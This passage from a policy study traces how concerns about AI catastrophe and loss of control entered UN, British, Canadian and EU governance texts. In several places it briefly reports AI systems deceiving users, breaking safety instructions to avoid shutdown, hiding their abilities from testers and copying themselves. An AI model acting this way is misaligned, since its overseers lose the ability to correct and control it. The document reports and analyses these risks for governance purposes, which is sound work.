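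Neither report identifies who drafted which passage, so Tallinn's contribution is unknown. He may have proposed the sentence on existential threat, or defended it against people who wanted to cut it. He was still a member when the Body removed the sentence from the chapter on risks, so his membership was not enough to keep it there.

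## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue: submissions of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the two bodies governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact. The Scientific Panel assesses research on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and outsiders together once a year. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned of "catastrophic outcomes" and a lack of reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems. The chairs of the first Dialogue listed neither point among the areas where they saw agreement. The Panel's membership and the news explain the report's wording better than any known submission does.

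### What the two bodies may do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They publish one report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can add shorter briefs on particular topics. They work from existing research and cannot demand information from companies. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can report that nobody knows how to control a certain kind of system, but it cannot tell governments to stop companies from building one.

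The Dialogue meets for up to two days and has seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity between countries
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- compatibility between different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Loss of control could come up under the themes of safety or human oversight, but the resolution presents all seven themes as ways to help AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides.

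Two ambassadors chair each Dialogue and write a non-binding summary. The second Dialogue, in 2027, matters more because its chairs must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. The General Assembly will review the Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, and may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue. Panel members therefore have some reason not to alienate too many governments.

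Both bodies must stay out of military AI, a limit that became stricter during the negotiations. In the second revision of the United Nations draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), "non-military domain" described only the Compact. The third revision applied the phrase to the resolution itself, and the fourth, of 17 July, extended it to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. This excludes autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command, where catastrophic risk is easiest to explain to diplomats. The boundary is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, because the same model could look for software flaws for a bank or an army.

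The negotiators also cut a reference to AI's "capabilities", which mattered to people worried about advanced AI. The first draft, as quoted in the International Chamber of Commerce's comments (ICC, 2025), had the Panel assess capabilities as well as risks, through "timely and adaptive outputs", a phrase that is also missing from the adopted text. A model may be able to plan a cyberattack long before anyone uses it for one, so a panel that looked only at impacts could miss the danger. The cut seems to have had little effect in practice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its mandate covers capabilities, and its first finding is about them.

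### Comments on the design

A varied group of outsiders sent comments on the design of the two bodies to the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain. One was Nabil, technology policy director of an American taxpayers' foundation, who submitted *How the UN can play a constructive but limited role*.

The best-documented reply from rights groups is ECNL and Global Partners Digital's *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue* (2025). The two organisations wanted the Panel to gather evidence, compare methods of assessing risk, and write guidelines for human-rights impact assessments. They suggested 50 to 100 members, including experts on labour and the environment, and wanted to stop companies from paying for members' participation. They argued that the Dialogue should identify AI systems to prohibit, such as facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing and social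 scoring.

An existential-risk organisation would also have welcomed parts of this reply. ECNL and Global Partners Digital asked for better benchmarks for auditing AI systems, as an international network of AI safety institutes had recently done. They also praised Britain's AI Safety Institute for being open about where experts disagree, and advised the Panel not to focus on consensus. A panel that reports disagreements can discuss a danger that half its members doubt, which it would probably leave out if they had to agree on every sentence.

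The resolution requires candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest, as the two organisations had asked. This rule is standard for expert bodies, so its inclusion is weak evidence that the organisations influenced the text. Their main request, for guidelines on impact assessment, is hard to reconcile with the ban on prescriptions.

### The consultation on the first Dialogue

The chairs of the first Dialogue, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, asked for written contributions in a letter of 18 March 2026, according to the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Their form allowed up to 300 words per answer and let respondents prioritise four of the seven themes. An automatic transcript of the opening session, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, suggests that about 1,600 contributions arrived, though the software garbled the number.

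The chairs then grouped the seven themes into four clusters, which a United Nations page sets out. They put human oversight, the theme closest to loss of control, in the cluster on human rights. The chairs had already proposed these clusters when CCG and GNI (2026), a research centre in Delhi and a coalition on free expression and privacy, replied on 7 May. Neither this reply nor those the rights coalitions sent the same day could therefore have prompted the grouping.

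No public reply to this consultation from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) or the Simon Institute has turned up, but either could have sent one of the 1,600. FLI's *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), written for the delegations, came out on 23 June, two weeks before they met, and follows the four clusters.

Under safety, FLI reported that AI agents could complete technical tasks that would take a person almost 17 hours, with a 50% success rate. It cited at least 44 documented cases of agents acting against a user's intention, including 25 in which the agent used deception to hide what it had done. Under the rights to life and health, it listed 33 deaths in AI-related incidents over about three months and an estimate of premature deaths from air pollution caused by AI computing. The fact sheet does not mention loss of control or extinction, which would be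 the largest possible violation of the right to life.

FLI also made no specific request, so nobody can measure its influence by comparing its requests with the outcome. This may have been good tactics, because the fact sheet gave delegates who read it several reasons to worry about control over AI without making a demand they could oppose.

### Loss of control as a transfer of autonomy

The Centre for Future Generations' (CFG) *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* deals with control more directly. CFG is a Brussels think tank that describes its purpose as bringing future generations into today's decisions about technology. Its submission does not mention extinction or the collapse of civilisation, so on this evidence CFG works in a related field but is not an existential-risk organisation.

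CFG argued that the Dialogue's themes share an underlying problem, an "ungoverned transfer of autonomy" from humans to systems that are opaque, unaccountable and hard to reverse. It proposed that governments measure an "autonomy gap", the difference between the autonomy the law allows a system and the autonomy it has in practice. For example, a law might let an AI system only recommend which benefit claims to refuse, while the officials who are supposed to decide approve every recommendation without reading it.

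This was a good way to raise the subject at the UN because it fits the official theme of human oversight, applies to schools and clinics as well as AI laboratories, and does not require a government to believe any forecast about superintelligence. CFG also connected it to an established right, freedom of thought, which it believes AI systems already interfere with.

But the phrase leaves out part of the original concern. "Transfer" suggests that somebody hands autonomy over and could decide not to. Many people who fear extinction from AI worry about a system that gains autonomy against its developers' wishes, perhaps after hiding its abilities from testers. The autonomy gap would show this only once the system was in use and someone had noticed. CFG's evidence that the gap can be measured is also weak. It is CFG's own record of enforcement actions under EU digital laws, which can show how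 often regulators act but not how independently an AI system behaves.

CFG's practical requests are closer to what an existential-risk organisation would want. It asked the Dialogue to require the companies building the most capable models to submit data on their systems' autonomy and capabilities. It also proposed chips that keep tamper-evident records of training runs for neutral verifiers to check, and compared this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. Such records would cover the development stage, which the Council of Europe's convention largely exempts. CFG also proposed a reporting line to the UN's disarmament office, which would be hard to fit within the Dialogue's non-military mandate.

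### Where the rights coalitions wanted the same things

The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), whose 25 members include ECNL and Global Partners Digital, asked the Dialogue to move beyond a narrow focus on "AI safety". It wanted governments to deal with harms people already suffer, such as exploitation in data work and online violence against women, instead of "hypothetical future risks". The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition that campaigns for people in the Global South, complained in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that a pro-industry approach tends to dominate debates on safety.

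Their proposals were less hostile to the existential-risk organisations' concerns than these remarks suggest. The Global Digital Justice Forum cited the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as evidence of growing harm. The Forum concluded that voluntary safety commitments had failed and that precaution should be the baseline for both developing and deploying AI. The Global Digital Rights Coalition supported moratoria on high-risk systems, partly to prevent "irreversible harms", and wanted risk assessments to cover foundation models as well as the products companies build on them.

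| Measure | CFG | Rights groups | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before release | Connect safety institutes' tests to UN reporting | Global Digital Justice Forum: mandatory risk assessments | Largely, though they may want different tests |
| Audits | Government experts to develop common methods | ECNL and Global Partners Digital: benchmarks for auditing | Yes |
| Irreversible harm | A study of what today's choices impose on future people | Global Digital Rights Coalition: precaution and moratoria | On the problem, less on the remedy |
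| Verifying training runs | Chips that keep tamper-evident records | No request | No |
| Remedies for people harmed | No request | Global Digital Justice Forum: remedies for rights violations in digital value chains | No |

Mandatory assessment before release is the most promising common ground between existential-risk and rights organisations. An inspector who tests for discrimination and one who tests whether a model can help design a pathogen both need access to the model and a law that makes the company cooperate. The organisations could campaign together for that law, but they would then have to agree on which tests it should require and who pays for them.

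The phrase "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, also hides a disagreement between the Global Digital Justice Forum and some safety advocates. The Forum wants a network of centres that would build up AI research in the Global South and spread AI capability more widely. The safety advocates mean a single, closely supervised project that would concentrate capability, developing the most dangerous systems so that companies don't.

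The Global Digital Rights Coalition also asked the UN to publish regular reports on the contributions it receives and how it uses them, if at all. Outsiders could then check an organisation's claim that it had influenced the Dialogue.

### The call for red lines

The Future Society's best-known effort of this period was the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which it organised outside the consultations with the French Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the call at the UN in September 2025, the same week the General Assembly launched the Dialogue. More than 200 public figures urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement.

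The call came out about a month after the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, so it cannot have influenced that text. Its organisers' examples of possible red lines combined the concerns of both camps, including AI control over nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, as well as mass surveillance and social scoring.

Several rights groups asked the first Dialogue for red lines too. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called agreed definitions of them a "critical outcome". The Global Digital Rights Coalition wanted recommendations on practices that human-rights law does not allow. The Future Society did not introduce the term, though it may have made it more familiar at the UN. Rights groups had used it in their 2021 campaign over the EU's AI Act, and the UN's advisory body had asked about red lines in its 2023 interim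 report.

The two camps would also draw the lines on different grounds. A ban on social scoring follows fairly directly from existing rights. A human-rights lawyer who wanted to ban a self-copying AI system that has not yet hurt anyone would have to argue that the risk alone justifies a ban.

### What the Panel published

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) said in a press release that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities and that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

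The report explicitly addresses both catastrophic misuse and loss of control. In the executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing risk, which may lead to "catastrophic outcomes". Its example is novices using AI for malicious purposes, from fraud to biotechnology. The panel adds that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that in laboratory tests some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. A later passage links deception by AI models to "loss-of-control scenarios". The summary does not mention extinction, and because its examples of misuse start with fraud, it is unclear how large a catastrophe the members had in mind.

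The Panel also explains why outsiders may not notice a dangerous system in time. Some models can tell when they are being tested and could hide their abilities. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The members write that without independent testing of the kind that medicines and aircraft undergo, safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". They cannot recommend mandatory testing, but their argument clearly implies that it is needed.

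The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned about releasing model weights. Researchers at the Global Priorities Institute had requested such a warning in 2024, but the UN's advisory body left it out. By 2026 the point was common in the research that the Panel was summarising, so the Panel's warning is weak evidence that the researchers' submission had a delayed effect.

### What the chairs of the Dialogue recorded

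The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 outside organisations. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that several leaders, including the President of Ireland, warned that companies were moving towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, with less human control. They argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds.

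UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the chairs identified in their summary. These are AI's promise for development if people weigh it against the risks, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None mentions loss of control, catastrophe or red lines. The four areas describe what the chairs thought participants agreed on, so the leaders' warnings may still appear elsewhere in the summary.

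The rights groups did better, at least in the wording. The chairs wrote that human rights must be considered throughout the AI life cycle, which the Global Digital Rights Coalition had requested in very similar terms. After the meeting, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* also set out what rights groups wanted in the summary. But governments had already committed in the Compact to protecting human rights throughout the life cycle, so the chairs could have taken the phrase from there.

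### Where the warnings came from

The Panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, both supported the call for red lines, and Bengio had also signed FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause. The preliminary report reflects a broad consensus among the 40 members, so the co-chairs could not simply have imposed its wording on loss of control. But both held such views before joining the Panel and did not need a submission to bring the subject to their attention. The Future Society may have strengthened their case by organising the call, or it may just have recruited people who already agreed with it.

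Diplomats could also learn about AI agents from the news. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a large cyberattack in which, by its estimate, AI had done 80–90% of the work. In April 2026 it restricted access to its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It later released a version with guardrails, but several companies reported that they could bypass the guardrails. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access, and the company took the model offline.

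The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists all these events in its fact sheet, but a foreign ministry could hardly have missed an order that cut off its own citizens. The leaders who warned about loss of control in July might well have done so even if no organisation had written to the UN. FLI could have made a small contribution by supplying a figure or an example for a speech.

The next Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as chairs of the meeting. They will have to negotiate the "common understandings" with governments. A state such as Ireland could ask for a sentence on loss of control, and the governments of countries where the leading AI companies are based could object.

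## National parliaments and the European Union: where catastrophic risk did enter the text

The EU's AI Act, a binding law, lists problems of human control over AI and models that copy themselves among the risks that companies and regulators should consider. In Britain, a parliamentary committee on human rights has recommended a ban on developing AI that could escape human control. The Act and the recommendation both go further than the UN and Council of Europe texts. FLI and The Future Society lobbied on the Act, and it contains some of what they wanted, but its clearest wording on loss of control came from government declarations. The British committee heard about extinction mostly from its own chair and an academic witness, while campaigners lobbied parliamentarians outside the inquiry.

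### A British human-rights committee and superintelligence

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has up to 12 members, drawn from all parties and both Houses of Parliament. Its official page *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* describes an inquiry into the regulation needed to safeguard human rights when people develop and use AI. Outsiders could submit evidence until 5 September 2025.

No public record of written evidence from FLI, CSER, The Future Society or the Simon Institute has turned up. None of the four gave oral evidence between December 2025 and February 2026, when the committee heard from Google, Meta, Microsoft and three regulators, among others.

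The members still discussed extinction. In *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*, Alton (2025) reported that as chair he had quoted warnings by Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton about existential threats from AI. According to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), he quoted Hawking again on 17 December and said the committee wondered what AI would mean for the human race.

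Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was one of that day's two witnesses. He told the committee that no company had explained how it would control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the smartest humans, and that it would be best never to build one. He wanted governments to borrow from the rules on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and ban the development of superintelligence wherever they had the power to.

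Yampolskiy also suggested telling dangerous projects from harmless ones by how varied their training data is. A biology tool might need only DNA data, while a general superintelligence would need almost all the data there is. This would give an inspector something definite to look for, but only if the company shared its data. Yampolskiy admitted that his measures would at best delay the problem.

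An unsolicited book may have been the most successful piece of lobbying. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative member, told the witnesses that he had been sent a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote it, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American existential-risk organisation. Swayne had read only the introduction, but he used the book to ask the witnesses how worried they were, on a scale of one to ten, about superintelligence and the right to life.

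Yampolskiy answered eleven. The other witness, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, answered four or five. He was more sceptical that superintelligence would arrive and wanted governments to build the capacity to respond quickly to harms, because nobody can predict most of them. But he also said that forecasters had underestimated AI's progress. In 2022 some of the best in the world gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two companies' systems then did it. He advised the committee not to let his answer discourage it from listening to people who answered eleven.

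The witness closest to an existential-risk organisation was Iulian Serban, who appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 January 2026. He represented LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI systems. When it launched in 2025, LawZero named FLI and Jaan Tallinn among its donors. Serban told the committee that current models were black boxes that showed deception and power-seeking, and that they could have "catastrophic consequences", including loss of life. He did not mention extinction when he introduced LawZero's work. He compared the industry's safety measures to patching an endlessly leaking roof with duct tape, because users keep finding new ways to phrase a dangerous question.

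A rights group could have made the same requests as LawZero. Serban wanted better protection for whistleblowers and regular audits by independent experts with full access to a model, its training data and the company's internal processes. He said auditors should look for problems such as bias in medical treatment and private data left in the training material.

The government was moving in the other direction. *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records the evidence that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. He described the talks at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit as an "insular, elite conversation" about very long-term risks, and welcomed the newer focus on present harms. When Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that Britain had no equivalent for AI of the prior approval it requires for medicines, he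 replied that AI was more like the internet. He said that regulators could act after release, and that the AI Security Institute, a government body, already tested models before release with companies' cooperation.

### What the committee recommended

The committee reported on 14 September 2026 and rejected much of the minister's case. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, a law firm's summary, sets out the committee's proposals for an AI bill. High-risk systems would need approval before release, and developers of powerful models would have to submit them to the AI Security Institute, which would gain statutory powers. The bill would also prohibit certain practices, after a public consultation on the details. Most are uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques, but the list also includes developing very powerful AI, such as superintelligence,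 that may be able to evade effective human control.

This explicitly reflects concern about loss of control, in a document entirely about human rights. Unusually, it also applies to development, which the Council of Europe's convention largely exempts.

The committee may have taken the proposal from Yampolskiy. He had asked for a ban on development nine months earlier, and none of the other published suggestions about prohibited practices is nearly as close to the committee's. LawZero's evidence also matches part of the report. According to a second law firm's summary, Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the report refers to witnesses who described models that nobody can fully understand or predict, and behaviour out of line with human values. Serban had made both points in almost the same words.

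But a committee member who had met campaigners could have proposed the ban without any help from the witnesses. In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton signed it a few days before Alton quoted him to the committee. ControlAI, a London campaign group that wants binding rules on the most powerful AI, was lobbying members of both Houses. The sponsor of a bill on superintelligence wrote in PoliticsHome about joining more than 125 parliamentarians who supported ControlAI's call.

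Events probably influenced the report too. The law firm's summary says the report cited the OpenAI security incident of July 2026 as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions, so the members were still revising the text that summer. But they can hardly have responded to the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown. Nation.Cymru's *Committee warns new AI Bill is needed to address human rights threats* notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made his call on the Saturday before the report came out on Monday.

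The ban may also have mattered less to the committee than to FLI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, lists subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling and biometric data as possible prohibitions, but leaves out superintelligence. The new chair, Alex Sobel, said the report was fundamentally about people knowing when AI is used in decisions that affect them. That focus was much closer to the evidence from rights groups. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* describes a submission on AI in welfare, policing, borders, schools and workplaces.

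Rights advocates had some reason to be wary of laws aimed only at the most advanced AI. In October 2025, according to the UK Parliament transcript, a witness criticised the government's plans for a bill that it had described as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness feared that such a narrow law would do nothing about systems such as ChatGPT. The committee recommended rules for both today's and tomorrow's models.

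None of this is law. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, wrote that the government was expected to reply by 14 November 2026. Privacy International reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

### Canada's lost bill

Canada came closer to legislating. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, defined harm as physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual. An AI disaster that killed thousands would have counted as harm to each of them, but the bill had no category for harm to society. The bill would have let a minister order a company to stop using a high-impact system that created a "serious risk of imminent harm". That clause would have covered some catastrophes, and it was in the bill before any committee heard evidence.

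AI Governance and Safety Canada, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, sent a brief to the House of Commons committee that studied the bill. The government's later amendments moved towards such concerns by adding duties for developers of general-purpose systems, who would have had to assess and reduce risks before release. But the industry minister had announced this category in a letter to the committee on 3 October 2023, about a week after its hearings began, and he sent the full wording in late November. The organisation could have prompted the category only if its brief, or an earlier private approach, had reached his department before October. ChatGPT and the EU's negotiations are simpler explanations, since the minister gave ChatGPT as his example and wanted Canadian law to fit with other countries'.

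For the AI bills in Brazil and Chile, no public record of a submission from an existential-risk organisation has turned up.

### How general-purpose models got into the EU's AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law built on the EU's product safety rules. A system's duties depended on its intended purpose, so software for choosing job candidates would face strict checks and a spam filter almost none. The proposal left a gap for general-purpose models, which have no single purpose. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on someone else's model would have been responsible for the tool's safety without being able to see how the model worked.

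FLI pointed out the gap in its comments on the proposal that August. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, first addressed general-purpose systems in November 2021 and largely exempted them. Under the French presidency in 2022, it instead proposed duties for their developers. Governments' ambassadors settled the Council's position on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted it in early December. The position postponed the detailed duties to a later act, and developers could avoid them by ruling out high-risk uses in their instructions.

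The release of ChatGPT therefore cannot explain why the subject was in the Council's text. Lobbying by the Future of Life Institute might, but others wanted the same thing. The institute's *Civil society letter GPAIS October 2022* (2022) (GPAIS stands for "general-purpose AI systems") dates from five weeks before the release. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group best known for its work on surveillance and corporate power, joined dozens of academics in warning that developers should not be able to avoid responsibility with a disclaimer.

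ChatGPT helps to explain why the European Parliament went further. Parliament's June 2023 position required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the final text in meetings known as trilogues. *AI Act Trilogue* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) set out FLI's requests for that stage. It mentioned weapons and alignment failures but argued mostly from concerns that EU politicians already had, such as discrimination, disinformation and the cost of compliance for small European firms. It also compared AI to aviation, a heavily regulated industry in which the risk of dying fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while traffic grew by 5% a year.

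The table compares their requests with the positions already on the negotiating table and with the adopted law.

| FLI's request, July 2023 | Existing positions | Adopted AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all general-purpose systems, including open-source ones | The Council covered them; the Parliament put most duties on foundation models | Covers all general-purpose models on the market, with lighter duties for most open-source ones |
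| Drop "broad data at scale" from the definition of a foundation model | In the Parliament's definition | Training on large amounts of data is only an example |
| Make developers check who their customers are and how they use the model | In neither position | No such duty |
| Have independent bodies assess the models | The Council wanted developers to assess themselves | Developers evaluate their own models; the EU's AI Office can test them too |
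| Stop developers from escaping duties by ruling out high-risk uses | The Council allowed this | No such escape for model developers, but a narrower one for makers of AI systems that others turn into high-risk products |
| Create an AI Office as a new EU agency | The Parliament wanted an AI Office | An office inside the Commission |

FLI mostly got what the Council or the Parliament already supported. It did not get the customer checks or the independent assessments, which were in neither institution's position. This is what we would expect if FLI's paper had made no difference, though the paper could also have helped one side defend its position.

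The definition is the exception. Brakel and Uuk warned that a condition about data could miss future models trained in simulated environments, and the negotiators removed it. Few politicians would have thought of this technical point themselves. The negotiators may have heard it from FLI or from the Commission's own specialists.

The Future Society has a better case for having influenced the structure of the rules. In September 2023 it proposed sorting general-purpose models into tiers, with the heaviest duties for the few most advanced. The Spanish presidency of the Council put forward its own tiered approach in October, and the adopted Act has two tiers. The timing is consistent with influence, but EU officials also had a precedent in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which puts extra duties on the largest online platforms because of their "systemic risks".

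### Where the wording on control came from

The upper tier consists of models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The impact may come from the models' reach or from "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition is a functional trace because extinction would harm all of these, though a developer could argue that extinction is not reasonably foreseeable.

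A model falls into this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Ten thousand chips that each carried out 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach that number in

10²⁵ / (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

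The explicit wording is in recital 110, which refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and the risk of models "making copies of themselves", alongside bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties by itself.

Most of that sentence can be traced to two earlier international texts. The phrase on control is word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed at Britain's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023. The passage on models copying themselves and the warning about chain reactions that could affect "an entire city" follow the code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days before. The recital attributes these concerns to "international approaches". The negotiators reached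 their political agreement on 8 December, so they had about five weeks to adopt the wording.

FLI attended the summit, but existential-risk researchers probably made their main contribution earlier. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. In July the White House listed self-replication among the risks that leading AI companies promised to examine, and the G7 code uses very similar wording. Nobody has shown that each step caused the next, but concern about self-replication seems to have reached EU law through a test and two sets of international promises, without depending on anyone's submission to Brussels.

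The Act also does more about models still in development than the Council of Europe's convention, because a company that plans to sell a very large model in the EU must report it while training is under way. But a company that used such a model only for internal research could argue that the Act does not apply because the model was never put on the market. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

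### Loss of control and fundamental rights in the code of practice

The Act left the details of these duties to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from nearly a thousand participants, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

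That chapter lists four systemic risks that upper-tier developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In wording about as clear as an existential-risk organisation could want, it describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and gives deception, self-replication and power-seeking as possible causes.

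Risks to fundamental rights are not on the fixed list. Developers must consider whether their model creates other systemic risks, including to rights, and assess any they find. A company can therefore decide that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk and assess it no further, but it must assess loss of control. The first draft, in November 2024, had treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside loss of control. By the third draft, in March 2025, the experts had moved discrimination to a list of optional risks, and rights groups objected strongly.

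The legal argument for the change is that the Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable models, and a small, old model can discriminate just as badly as a new one. Other parts of the Act, along with data-protection and equality law, also deal with biased decisions. But the Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights, and one widely used model could spread the same bias through thousands of recruitment tools at once. The rights groups were right that the final code made this risk easier to overlook.

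Loss of control has a more secure place than human rights in the most detailed of the European texts. At the UN, by contrast, governments kept adding human rights to the drafts while phrases about catastrophe disappeared.

### What made the difference

The legal basis helped catastrophic risk enter the text, because product-safety law lets legislators set conditions before a product is sold, without having to show that it has infringed anyone's rights. But the Commission's 2021 proposal had the same legal basis and no rules for general-purpose models, and the British committee, whose remit is human rights, recommended a stricter measure than the EU has adopted.

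Having something concrete to regulate seems to have mattered more. Officials can write a duty to test models above a certain size, identify the companies that have such models and check whether they ran the tests. A duty about AI's effect on the future of humanity is much harder to draft. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a crude measure of danger, since better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, but negotiators could bargain over it without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe was.

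Timing was at least as important. The Act was still being negotiated when ChatGPT came out, and the G7 and Bletchley texts appeared just before the final agreement. If the negotiations had ended in 2022, the Act would probably have had the Council's weaker rules and no recital on control.

Because FLI and The Future Society had kept lobbying, they knew the draft well by the time politicians became interested and were able to use these events. That is a good reason to start early, even if nobody is listening. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. FLI campaigned against this, as did rights groups and many academics, but the Parliament's negotiators had the power to refuse it. The organisations may have made the negotiators more determined, though the published texts cannot show by how much.

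Canada's government also proposed rules for general-purpose systems within weeks of the EU's agreement. The bill was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and the proposed rules lapsed with the bill.

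## Whether human-rights language can carry extinction risk

On 14 September 2026, the day the British committee recommended its ban, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, sent governments and AI companies a letter about AI's "existential risks". Less than a year earlier, the Council of Europe's human-rights commissioner had dismissed fears of extinction as a distraction. Human-rights law gives states a reason to guard against an AI catastrophe, but the duty is weaker than the size of the loss would suggest. It is a better basis for testing and monitoring than for bans, and few people could enforce it in court.

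### The argument from the right to life

The argument is short:

1. States must protect people's lives against foreseeable threats.
2. Human extinction would kill everyone and so end every right.
3. States must therefore act against any credible risk of extinction, including one from AI.

The best legal support for the duty to protect life is General Comment 36, which the UN's Human Rights Committee adopted in 2018. The Committee's 18 independent experts monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Their general comments explain how they interpret it and are not binding, though courts often cite them. The Committee wrote that states must protect people from "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including threats from private companies, and that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. It expects governments to plan for disasters such as radioactive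 accidents and massive cyberattacks. It also condemned nuclear weapons partly because they can destroy human life "on a catastrophic scale". A lawyer could apply this language to a pandemic designed with AI without stretching it far.

Extinction would end every right, but this point adds less than it seems to. Courts consider violations against particular people, so they would treat extinction as about eight billion deaths. The absence of later generations counts for little unless future people have rights too. The right to life is also a poor fit for a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their societies to AI systems. The Covenant's rights to self-determination and to take part in public affairs would be a better basis for objecting to that outcome.

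### Foreseeable threats and small probabilities

A 1993 decision about nuclear missiles is a discouraging precedent for bringing extinction risk under human-rights law. Several thousand people in the Netherlands had complained to the Human Rights Committee that their government's plan to host American cruise missiles endangered their lives. The Committee rejected the complaint because the plan had not put them in imminent danger of death. Nobody could state the probability of the catastrophe they feared, and anyone who sued over extinction risk from AI today would have the same problem.

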